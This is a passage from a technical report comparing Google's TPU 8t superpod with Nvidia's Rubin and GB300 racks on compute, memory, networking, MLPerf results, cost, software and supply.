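Each GPU in the GB300 rack has 18 NVLink connections, according to Wccftech, and the rack has 18 switches, so every GPU links directly to every switch. A GPU splits the data it sends to another GPU across the switches, and each part crosses only one of them. It can reach any of the other 71 GPUs at full speed without relaying the data through other chips, which a torus often requires.

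The superpod's 9,600 chips should be compared with 72 GPUs, the number that NVLink joins in the rack Nvidia sells. Some reports give a much larger figure. According to Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks*, Nvidia's current chips reach 576 GPUs in a single NVLink deployment. Wccftech lists 576 as the maximum that the GB300's generation of NVLink supports. Nvidia also offers blocks of eight racks, which also contain 576 GPUs, but NVLink does not connect one rack to another.

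### Chip against chip

Nvidia rates Rubin at 50 PFLOPS of FP4 compute for inference and 35 PFLOPS for training. The inference rating assumes that the chip can save work by exploiting zeros. The training rating is dense, which means it assumes no such savings, and it is 2.8 times the 8t's 12.6 PFLOPS. Comparing the 8t with Rubin's inference rating instead would make Rubin look four times as fast.

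The table uses dense rates. The GB300's FP4 rate and memory bandwidth come from SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, and the 8t's FP8 and BF16 rates are the estimates given earlier.

| Per chip | TPU 8t | GB300 GPU | Rubin GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak in FP4 | 12.6 PFLOPS | 15 PFLOPS | 35 PFLOPS |
| Peak in FP8 | 6.3 PFLOPS (inferred) | 5 PFLOPS | 17.5 PFLOPS |
| Peak in BF16 | 3.15 PFLOPS (inferred) | 2.5 PFLOPS | 4 PFLOPS |
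| HBM capacity | 216 GB | 288 GB | 288 GB |
| HBM bandwidth | 6.5 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s |
| Scale-up bandwidth, both directions | 2.4 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | 3 TB/s |

Two of Rubin's figures have changed since its launch. In January 2026, Tom's Hardware gave its memory bandwidth as 22 TB/s, but Nvidia's product page now lists 19.2. ServeTheHome reports that, at Hot Chips, Nvidia quoted 800 PB/s for a 100 MW data centre. Nvidia expects such a site to hold 40,000 GPUs, so each would have 20 TB/s, which is closer to 19.2 than to 22. The product page also lists 3 TB/s for NVLink, although Nvidia's November article still gives 3.6.

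A Rubin GPU has 2.8 times the 8t's FP4 arithmetic rate and 2.9 times its memory bandwidth, so the ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth is almost the same on both chips. Rubin can do about 1,820 FP4 operations for each byte it moves to or from HBM, compared with about 1,930 for the 8t. A matrix product limited by memory bandwidth on one chip will therefore usually be limited by it on the other.

The picture changes in BF16, where Rubin's peak is only about 1.3 times the 8t's inferred rate. Even a small share of BF16 work therefore costs Rubin a lot of time. With 85% of the matrix arithmetic in FP4 and 15% in BF16, as in the earlier example, Rubin's average peak is:

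1 / (0.85/35 + 0.15/4) ≈ 16.2 PFLOPS

The BF16 part takes 61% of that time. The 8t averages about 8.7 PFLOPS on the same recipe, and a GB300 GPU averages about 8.6. Rubin's lead over the 8t therefore shrinks from 2.8 times to 1.9 times. If FP8 could replace BF16 in the recipe, the lead would return to 2.8 times. All of this depends on the inferred BF16 rate for the 8t.

### Equal peak speed

Matching the superpod's 121 exaflops takes 3,456 Rubin GPUs, which is exactly 48 racks.

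| | One TPU 8t superpod | 48 Vera Rubin racks |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 9,600 | 3,456 |
| Peak in FP4 | 121 EFLOPS | 121 EFLOPS |
| Peak in BF16 | 30 EFLOPS (inferred) | 14 EFLOPS |
| HBM capacity | 2.07 PB | 1.0 PB |
| HBM bandwidth | 63 PB/s | 66 PB/s |
| Scale-up bandwidth, both directions | 23 PB/s | 10 PB/s |
| Scale-out bandwidth, both directions | 0.96 PB/s | 1.6 PB/s |

The superpod's clearest advantage is memory capacity. At 16.6 bytes per parameter, it can hold a model of about 125 trillion parameters, while the Nvidia racks can hold one of about 60 trillion. Few developers need models that large, but spare memory can also hold intermediate values from the forward pass.

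Total memory bandwidth is nearly equal, with the Rubin racks ahead by 6%. With Rubin's original figure of 22 TB/s, the racks would have had 76 PB/s, a lead of about 20%.

The superpod has more than twice the total scale-up bandwidth of the 48 Rubin racks, but the racks have 1.6 times its total scale-out bandwidth. The racks need more scale-out bandwidth because 47 out of every 48 GPUs are in a different rack from any given GPU. Bandwidth per GPU falls from 1,500 GB/s within a Rubin rack to 225 GB/s between racks. Bandwidth per 8t chip falls further, from 1,200 to 50 GB/s, but only for data leaving the superpod, which has 133 times as many chips as a rack has GPUs.

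The racks have fewer chips than the superpod, so they should have fewer failures. If every chip lasts five years on average, the racks would have a failure every 12.7 hours and the superpod every 4.6 hours. But a Rubin GPU is a larger and more complicated package than an 8t, and may fail more often.

### The same training layout on both machines

A torus suits regular exchanges between neighbouring chips, and its capacity for them grows as chips are added, without any packet switches. A switched rack handles irregular exchanges better because any GPU can send data to any other at full speed, but only among the 72 GPUs in the rack.

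Most dense training uses regular exchanges between chips, and the earlier layout of 4 × 40 × 60 chips shows how both machines handle them. Groups of four chips split each weight matrix, and fully sharded data parallelism spreads the weights over all the groups. On Nvidia's racks, each group is four Rubin GPUs connected by NVLink, with 18 groups per rack. For the same batch, each Rubin group processes 2.8 times as many tokens as a TPU group because the Nvidia system has fewer groups.

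The times below are for one forward pass through the feed-forward part of a layer, with BF16 numbers on the links.

| | TPU 8t superpod | 48 Vera Rubin racks |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of four chips | 2,400 | 864 |
| Tokens per group | 8,192 | 22,756 |
| Arithmetic at FP4 peak | 0.17 ms | 0.17 ms |
| Exchanging token values and partial sums | 0.50 ms on the X axis | 0.37 ms on NVLink |
| Gathering weights inside the fast network | 0.34 ms on the Y and Z axes | 0.17 ms on NVLink |
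| Fetching weights from other racks | None | 0.06 ms on the outer network |
| Time that the busiest links are in use | 0.50 ms | 0.54 ms |

On the torus, the two exchanges use different links and can run at the same time, but the Y and Z links sit idle for the last third of the exchange along X. On Nvidia's rack, both exchanges share NVLink, so the total time is the sum of their times, but no link sits idle while there is data to send.

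The racks do well here because software can gather the weights in two stages. The 18 groups in a rack need the same weights, so each GPU fetches only an eighteenth of its share from other racks and gets the rest over NVLink from other GPUs in its rack. Fetching each GPU's whole share over the outer network would take 1.2 ms.

The two machines therefore spend about the same time on communication in this example, even though their group sizes differ greatly. Communication would limit both at the FP4 peak, since the exchanges take about three times as long as the arithmetic. Real times would depend on how well the software overlaps communication with arithmetic and on congestion in the outer network.

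Mixture-of-experts models give the switched rack more of an advantage. In the earlier example, each 8t chip sent 1.07 GB per layer to the experts. The same batch on Rubin gives each GPU about 3 GB to send:

| Where the experts are | TPU 8t | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| One 64-chip torus or one rack | 2.7 ms | 2.0 ms |
| A 256-chip slice | 5.4 ms | |
| The whole machine | 16 ms | 13 ms |

The 256-chip slice is the fairest match for one rack because its peak FP4 performance is about 1.3 times the rack's. The slice takes more than twice as long because packets on the torus need several hops. Both systems are slow across the whole machine. The figure for the racks assumes an outer network that can carry every GPU's traffic at full rate.

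### What MLPerf has measured

The main public comparison of training hardware is MLPerf Training, in which companies train the same models to a set accuracy and report how long it took. The industry consortium MLCommons published two rounds in 2026, v6.0 in June and v6.1 in November. Google took part in both, but neither appears to include a TPU 8t result. Google's ten results in November were for Ironwood and for Nvidia GPUs that it rents out.

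Rubin made its first appearance in November. Nvidia compared it with the GB300 on the same number of GPUs:

| Test | Type of model or training | GPUs | Speedup of Rubin over GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 671B | Mixture of experts | 1,024 | 2.0 times |
| gpt-oss 20B | Mixture of experts | 64 | 1.6 times |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Dense | 72 | 1.6 times |
| Llama 2 70B LoRA | Dense, adapting a trained model | 72 | 1.5 times |
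| FLUX.1 | Image generation | 72 | 1.5 times |
| Qwen3.5 397B | Reinforcement learning | 64 | 1.4 times |
| DLRMv4 | Recommendation | 128 | 1.4 times |

Every measured gain is smaller than the increase in Rubin's hardware specifications. Its peak is 2.3 times the GB300's in FP4 and 3.5 times in FP8, and its memory bandwidth is 2.4 times as high. The best result, on DeepSeek-V3, is close to the 1.9 times expected from the recipe's mix of FP4 and BF16. Nvidia may still improve the software, and it has already reported faster unverified times on three tests. But the results are a good reason not to expect the 8t to train 2.7 times as fast as Ironwood just because its published peak is 2.7 times as high.

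Nvidia projects on its product page that Rubin will need a quarter as many GPUs as the older GB200 to train a 10-trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model in a month. That fourfold gain is larger than the 3.5-fold increase in FP4 training performance that Tom's Hardware reported in January.

MLPerf also shows how well large clusters scale. Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, reports that DeepSeek-V3 took 16 minutes on 256 Rubin GPUs and about four on 1,024, an efficiency of about 97%. Larger clusters did less well in June. The cloud company CoreWeave trained the same model on GB300 racks, with these times in MLCommons' *MLPerf Training v6.0 Supplemental Discussion* (2026):

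| GPUs | Time | Efficiency compared with 2,048 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 5.54 min | 100% |
| 4,096 | 3.09 min | 90% |
| 8,192 | 2.02 min | 69% |

Four times as many GPUs finished the job only 2.7 times as fast. CoreWeave calls this "near-linear scaling efficiency", the same phrase Google uses in its claim about a million chips. Large clusters are difficult to use efficiently in this test because the model is small for so many GPUs and the run lasts two minutes.

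Microsoft's Azure tested scaling by measuring how long each training step took as the cluster grew. According to Feedbagel's *Azure achieves record MLPerf training time for Llama 405B using 8,192-GPU cluster*, steps took about 1.27 seconds on both 7,168 and 8,192 GPUs. Azure reports this as 99.8% efficiency, but the cluster grew by only 14%. Azure credits a layout that keeps urgent exchanges on NVLink and uses the outer network for traffic that can overlap with arithmetic. The 8,192 GPUs were in 128 racks, so the job used 64 of each rack's 72 GPUs. Models divide more easily among 64 chips than among 72, and the other eight GPUs can serve as spares.

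Nvidia's largest MLPerf cluster has more chips than a superpod. In November, it trained DeepSeek-V3 on 10,240 GB300 GPUs, the fastest result of the round on that model, and Azure used the same number of GB200 GPUs. A job can therefore use ten thousand chips even when each NVLink group is small.

The closest to a direct comparison between Google's chips and Nvidia's Rubin GPUs was a new reinforcement learning test, in which a model learns to write code by attempting problems and having its answers scored. 格隆汇's *谷歌云公布了第七代Ironwood TPU的10项测试结果* (2026), a Chinese financial news brief, reports that 640 Ironwood chips finished in 18.02 minutes. Nvidia's 1,024 Rubin GPUs took 10.44 minutes.

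| System | Chips | Time | Chips × time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ironwood | 640 | 18.02 min | 11,533 chip-minutes |
| Vera Rubin | 1,024 | 10.44 min | 10,691 chip-minutes |

Each Rubin GPU thus did only about 8% more work per minute than an Ironwood chip, although its FP8 peak is 3.8 times as high. The comparison somewhat favors Ironwood, because smaller clusters usually run more efficiently. Reinforcement learning also spends much of its time generating text, which depends less on peak arithmetic speed. Google ran generation and learning at the same time, and its training chips waited for less than 3% of the run. In the headline of *MLPerf Training v6.1*, hardware journalist Schilling (2026) described Google as keeping pace in the round.

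There is less evidence of this kind for pretraining, the 8t's main purpose. In the June round, nobody entered a non-Nvidia system for DeepSeek-V3, gpt-oss 20B or Llama 3.1 405B, according to Wccftech. On Llama 3.1 8B, the fastest non-Nvidia system took 58.63 minutes and Nvidia's took 4.46, but Nvidia used 1,024 GPUs, so the times don't compare equal numbers of chips. xpu.pub argues that an 8t entry "would reveal exactly how competitive it is".

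### Cost and power

Google argues for the 8t more on the cost of the whole system than on the speed of each chip. xpu.pub expects the 8t to be cheaper for Google to deploy and operate than Nvidia's Rubin. Nobody outside Google has measured this, because Google hasn't published a price.

One Rubin GPU has 2.8 times the peak FP4 throughput of a TPU 8t. At equal utilisation, an 8t would therefore have to cost at most 36% as much per hour to match the Rubin GPU's training speed per dollar. On the mixed recipe with 15% BF16, the limit rises to 54%.

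The best independent evidence on cost concerns inference on Ironwood. For a benchmark report in September 2026, SemiAnalysis ran the Qwen3.5 397B model in FP8 on Ironwood and on Nvidia's B200 and B300, which are Blackwell GPUs in smaller servers. Some of the figures appear in 卜, in *SemiAnalysis：谷歌TPU杀入英伟达腹地，Ironwood每美元性能最高领先B200 50%*. With each user receiving 20 tokens per second:

| | Ironwood | B200 | B300 |
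|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second per chip | 9,364 | 8,903 | 8,925 |
| Ironwood's advantage in tokens per dollar | | 50% | 96% |

Ironwood's throughput was only 5% higher, so nearly all of its advantage came from price. The figures imply that an hour on Ironwood cost about 70% as much as an hour on a B200 and a little over half as much as one on a B300. If the 8t were priced at a similar discount relative to Rubin, it would cost about as much as Rubin for the same work on the mixed recipe, but more for work that runs entirely in FP4.

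Nvidia's systems beat Ironwood in some comparisons. The B200 delivered more performance per dollar at response times of around 30 seconds. The GB300 NVL72 was about 30% better per dollar than Ironwood at medium response times, though it used separate GPUs for reading prompts and writing answers, an optimisation the Ironwood system didn't yet have. Nvidia also kept its advantage in FP4, which Ironwood can't speed up.

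SemiAnalysis calculated costs for both Google and its customers. At Google's internal cost, Ironwood's advantage in busy conditions grew to as much as 77% over the B200 and 130% over the B300. Google may not pass its savings on to customers, so the 8t could be an excellent deal for training Gemini but a less remarkable one for a company that rents it. SemiAnalysis's 2025 study also covered Ironwood, so it doesn't establish how the 8t compares either.

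Power is harder to compare, because the estimate for the 8t is too rough to show which system uses less. Nvidia plans for 40,000 Rubin GPUs in a 100 MW data centre, or 2.5 kW per GPU, including its share of the rest of the site. The 3,456 GPUs that match a superpod's FP4 peak would therefore use about 8.6 MW, less than the 11 to 14 MW estimated earlier for the superpod. On the mixed recipe, matching the superpod would take about 5,150 GPUs and 13 MW.

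### Running PyTorch on TPUs

Apart from chip speed, software is the strongest reason to choose Nvidia. Most AI developers write their models in PyTorch, and engineers have spent years making it fast on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) says Nvidia's software and large developer community have historically protected it from competitors.

Google could manage without such a community while it was its own main customer. As xpu.pub points out, Nvidia has to support many customers' models, whereas Google has only a few important workloads of its own, which its engineers can tune by hand. But outside customers bring their own code, usually in PyTorch.

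Until recently, PyTorch programs reached the TPU through TorchAX, which translated them into JAX. According to 卜, this caused problems with low-level optimisation and with software for serving models. Google's replacement, TorchTPU, makes the TPU an ordinary PyTorch device. It works in four steps:

1. The developer moves the model to the TPU by changing the device name from "cuda" to "tpu".
2. PyTorch's own tools record the model's operations as a graph.
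3. TorchTPU converts the graph to StableHLO, a standard description of operations on tensors.
4. XLA compiles that description into a program for the TPU.

PyTorch's usual tools for data parallelism and fully sharded data parallelism also work. TorchTPU supports eager mode too, in which PyTorch runs each operation as soon as the program reaches it. Developers like this for debugging, but it limits XLA's ability to plan ahead and fuse operations, so long training runs would normally use the compiled path.

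Changing the device name isn't enough to make every program run fast on a TPU. Many training teams have written their own CUDA kernels for attention or expert routing, and these don't run on a TPU. The teams have to rewrite them in Pallas or rely on XLA's version.

TorchTPU is also new. Vahdat and Lohmeyer announced a preview for selected customers in April 2026. In September it was still in private testing, and Google planned to open-source it around the PyTorch conference in October. Shan and colleagues report that by November Google was working with Meta's PyTorch team and with the developers of vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for serving models. That work mainly helps inference. A team planning a long training run on thousands of 8t chips would have little public experience to draw on unless it used JAX.

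MLPerf results give a rough idea of how much more widely Nvidia's hardware is used. In November, about 80% of entries in the main division used it, and they came from 20 organisations, including cloud companies, server makers and a university. Nvidia was also the only supplier with results on all seven tests. A company that trains on Nvidia's GPUs can take its code to another cloud or buy its own racks, whereas one that chooses the 8t has to rely on Google.

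### Nvidia's GPUs on Google's network

Google also sells access to Nvidia's systems. Its A5X instances will offer the Vera Rubin NVL72, with Virgo connecting the racks. Vahdat and Lohmeyer put the maximum at 80,000 GPUs in one data centre and 960,000 across several sites.

| Largest Virgo network in one data centre | TPU 8t | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 134,400 | 80,000 |
| Peak in FP4 | 1,693 EFLOPS | 2,800 EFLOPS |
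| HBM capacity | 29 PB | 23 PB |

Google's largest Nvidia cluster would thus have about 1.7 times the peak FP4 speed of its largest 8t cluster, with 40% fewer chips. Across multiple sites, 960,000 Rubin GPUs would have about 2.7 times the peak FP4 speed of a million 8t chips. The 8t therefore surpasses Nvidia's systems in the number of chips in one tightly linked group, but not in total computing speed, even in Google's own data centres.

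Vahdat and Lohmeyer explain the offer by saying that customers have different workloads. A customer with a lot of CUDA code can keep using it on A5X, with Google's network and storage. Switching to the 8t has to save that customer enough money to justify the cost of moving the code.

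## Who makes the TPU 8t, who will use it and when

Customers willing to rewrite their code for the TPU 8t still need access to the chips, and the number Google can offer depends on several other companies.

### From architecture to finished chip

Google designs the architecture, which covers the computing units, the memory, the links between chips and the instructions that XLA produces. A design partner typically turns an architecture like this into a physical layout of transistors and wires, supplies ready-made circuits such as those that drive fast links, and manages production with the factory.

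For the 8t, that partner is reportedly Broadcom, an American chip company that also worked on earlier TPUs. MediaTek, a Taiwanese company best known for phone processors, reportedly leads on the 8i. heise online, which reports this split, also says Google is negotiating with a third company, Marvell, about further versions. According to Tom's Hardware, Broadcom held an exclusive role from 2015 until MediaTek joined the programme in December 2025. Reports on the supply chain often use the chips' codenames, which StorageReview gives as Sunfish for the 8t and Zebrafish for the 8i.

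Having two partners strengthens Google's position in price negotiations, as heise online points out. It does less to secure supply, because TSMC in Taiwan makes both chips.

The high-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes from other suppliers. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of the world's HBM, and Google may buy from more than one of them. The last stage is packaging, which joins the compute die, the I/O die and the six memory stacks into one unit. TSMC does this for many AI chips and probably does it for the 8t.

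### A 3 nm or a 2 nm chip

Reports differ on the manufacturing process. Tom's Hardware writes that TSMC makes both the 8t and the 8i on its N3 family of processes, the 3-nanometre generation. heise online writes that TSMC "apparently" makes at least the compute dies in 2-nanometre technology. The nanometre figures name successive generations of manufacturing and no longer measure any part of a transistor.

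N3 seems more likely because Tom's Hardware states a specific process family as fact, while heise online hedges. But neither report quotes Google on this, so the question remains open.

A newer manufacturing process usually fits more transistors in the same area and uses less power for the same work, but each wafer costs more. If the 8t is a 2 nm chip, more of its claimed gain in performance per watt came from TSMC's manufacturing process, and less from Google's design and the switch to FP4.

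### Availability and price

At the launch, Google said that both chips would be available later in the year, according to Quartz (2026). Its statements have changed little since then:

| Date in 2026 | Statement |
|---|---|
| 22 April | Vahdat's announcement describes both chips as "coming soon" |
| 22 July | Google's chief executive lists the 8t among the accelerators that Google offers |
| 14 November | Google Cloud's product page still describes the 8t as "coming soon" |

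Some customers may have had access to the 8t by July, before its general release. On the *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said "we offer" a range of accelerators that includes the 8t, the 8i and Nvidia's Vera Rubin, which suggests that customers could already use the chip. However, Google Cloud's product page marks Ironwood and Trillium "generally available" and links to documentation for both, but not for the 8t. Cloud companies often give selected customers early access to a product.

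Ironwood gives some idea of the normal wait between announcement and release. Google announced it in April 2025, and Vahdat and Lohmeyer announced its general availability about seven months later, on 6 November. The same interval would have put the 8t's release at around 19 November 2026. Google Cloud's page still listed the chip as "coming soon" on 14 November, but it was not late by that measure, and Google had until the end of December to keep its promise.

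Google's price for the 8t, once published, might not settle the performance-per-dollar claim for the largest buyers, because Google also sells complete TPU systems. In *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026), Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, describes such a system as hardware, system software, compilers and optical networking sold together. A price for the whole system would be hard to compare with an hourly rate for a chip.

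### Whether Google has trained Gemini on it

Google usually uses a new TPU itself before outside customers can rent it, so the first large training run on the 8t will probably be for a Gemini model. There is no public evidence that such a run has happened.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* states that the company trained the model on TPUs, and SemiAnalysis writes that Gemini 3 was trained entirely on them. Google released the model in November 2025, five months before it announced the 8t, so the training much more likely ran on earlier TPUs than on the 8t.

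Gemini 4 is a better candidate. Pichai said in July 2026 that Google had started its "most ambitious pre-training run yet" for this model, but he didn't name the hardware. In April, heise online had reported that eighth-generation systems would be operational later in 2026. A run that had begun by July could have started on early 8t systems, on Ironwood, or on both, with different chips for different parts of the work.

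Confirmation that Google had trained a Gemini model on the TPU 8t would be valuable because the training run would test the FP4 arithmetic, the torus and the recovery software together for weeks. That would be a much more thorough test than a benchmark run that lasts a few minutes.

### The TPU 8tx

The TPU 8tx, which Google announced on 9 November 2026, uses the 8t's silicon for confidential inference. It is meant to protect data from the people who run the data centre.

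Encryption normally protects data while it is stored or crossing a network. A processor has to decrypt the data to compute with it, and someone who controls the machine might then be able to read it. Dotson (2026) explains in *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family* that the 8tx has a secure enclave, a protected area of its hardware that isolates both the customer's data and the model's weights. A company that has spent a great deal on training a model may not want to expose its weights on someone else's computers.

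The host processor has to be part of this protection, which may be why the 8tx has AMD hosts. AMD's fifth-generation EPYC processors can encrypt the memory of each virtual machine with a key that the cloud operator's software can't read.

Tom's Hardware notes that Google has given no specifications, price or shipping date for the 8tx. If it runs the 8t's silicon at the same speed with the same memory, it would take 31 milliseconds to read 200 GB from HBM, compared with 23 on the 8i. It would therefore write answers more slowly than the 8i, but it would process long prompts up to 25% faster, because arithmetic is the limit there. Customers would choose it mainly for its security.

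The 8tx also uses the 8i's Boardfly network instead of the torus. With the 8i's maximum of 1,024 active chips, it would have a peak of 12.9 exaflops in FP4, about a ninth of a superpod's. That would explain why Google Cloud recommends the 8tx for small-scale training but not for the largest models.

Tom's Hardware quotes Google as saying that reusing silicon this way lets it produce specialised systems "in a matter of months rather than years". The 8tx came less than seven months after the 8t, while the original pair took two years. But each chip used in an 8tx is unavailable for the superpods.

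### Which customers have committed to what

Many companies use TPUs, but public statements rarely specify which generation they use. Kurian said in October 2026 that Google had more than 100 significant TPU customers. Less than two weeks later, Vahdat put the number at "nearly 100", including AI labs, trading firms, retailers and universities. They probably counted or rounded differently.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has made the largest known commitments to use TPUs. In October 2025 it announced that it would use up to a million of them, with more than a gigawatt of capacity due in 2026. In April 2026 it announced a further agreement with Google and Broadcom for several gigawatts of "next-generation" TPU capacity, starting in 2027. That date would fit the 8t, the 8i or a later chip.

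| Customer or partner | What is public | Chip named |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Up to a million TPUs, then several gigawatts from 2027 | TPUs, then "next-generation" TPUs |
| Meta | A recent move to TPUs | TPUs |
| Citadel Securities | Research workloads run two to four times as fast, at 30% lower cost | Ironwood |
| Lightricks | Training of video models with 13 billion parameters | TPUs |
| Thinking Machines Lab, Hudson River Trading, Boston Dynamics | Named as TPU customers | TPUs |
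| Oracle, Crux AI | Agreements to offer TPU systems to their own customers | TPU systems |

The entry for Meta comes from Tom's Hardware, those for Citadel Securities and Lightricks from Google Cloud's product page, and the three that share a row from Pichai (2026), in *Q1 2026 earnings call*. None of these statements mentions the TPU 8t. In July, Pichai also listed Pfizer, Roche and Deutsche Börse, among others, but as customers for Google's AI infrastructure in general, which also includes Nvidia's GPUs.

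Google does not report how much of its future business depends on TPUs. Its cloud backlog, the value of contracts it has signed but not yet fulfilled, was more than $460 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $514 billion in the second. The second-quarter backlog equals about four years of sales at the third quarter's rate of $30.7 billion per quarter. Contracts that long will probably use several generations of chips, so even a large TPU agreement is weak evidence of demand for the 8t.

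In April, TechTarget quoted the commentator Carvalho as saying that TPUs were "mostly for Google use, with some usage by Anthropic". The customer numbers from October and November make that description look dated, although they don't show what share of the chips Google keeps.

### TPUs in other companies' data centres

Until 2026, outside customers could use TPUs only in Google's cloud. Pichai announced in April that Google would begin delivering the chips to select customers for their own data centres. By October, Kurian was describing sales of TPU systems as "a meaningful contributor" to revenue growth. Most of the systems sold by then were probably Ironwood or older, since the 8t was not yet generally available.

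These sales and the agreements with Oracle and Crux AI reduce one disadvantage of TPUs compared with Nvidia's GPUs, because a customer may be able to move to another data centre without rewriting its code. The customer would still depend on Google for the chips and much of the software.

A buyer installing a full superpod would need room for 300 racks, liquid cooling, optical switches and, by the earlier estimate, 11 to 14 MW of power. If Google kept the 64-chip cube, a buyer could start with two racks, the smallest unit with the full wiring, which would together draw about 73 to 93 kW. Google has not said whether it will sell the 8t this way or in what sizes.

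### What limits the supply

Pichai said in July that Google continued "to be supply constrained". He was talking about demand for its AI models and didn't specify what was scarce. An AI chip needs advanced packaging, HBM and electricity, and a shortage of any one of them can limit how many chips go into use.

Packaging is difficult because the memory stacks have to sit right next to the compute die, with thousands of very fine connections between them. Only a few factories can do this in large volumes, and TSMC's also serve Nvidia and other chip companies. Faults are also expensive, because the factory usually can't recover the good parts from a failed package. An 8t package has eight main parts (two dies and six memory stacks). If each part had a 99% chance of surviving assembly (an invented figure), about 92% of packages would work, and each of the rest might contain seven good parts.

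The demand for memory is easier to calculate:

| | HBM stacks | Memory chips, at 12 per stack |
|---|---|---|
| One TPU 8t | 6 | 72 |
| One superpod | 57,600 | 691,200 |
| A million TPU 8t chips | 6 million | 72 million |

With six memory stacks per chip, the 57,600 stacks in a superpod supply 9,600 chips, whereas they would be enough for only 7,200 if each chip had eight. HBM3E may also be easier to obtain than the newer HBM4 that Nvidia and AMD want, although the same three companies make both and can shift production between them.

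Even so, the 8t needs a lot of memory for its speed. It has about 17 GB of HBM per petaflops of peak FP4, while Nvidia's Rubin has about 8 GB. If memory were the only shortage, the same amount of HBM would provide about twice as much peak FP4 performance in Rubin GPUs as in 8t chips. Google could still prefer the 8t because Google avoids paying Nvidia's margin and the extra memory is useful for large models.

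Electricity limits how many finished chips Google and its customers can switch on. By the earlier power estimate, one gigawatt would run 71 to 91 superpods, or roughly 690,000 to 870,000 chips. A million chips would need about 1.1 to 1.5 GW. New power plants and grid connections often take years, while Google now releases new TPUs every year, so a site planned around one generation may run the next.
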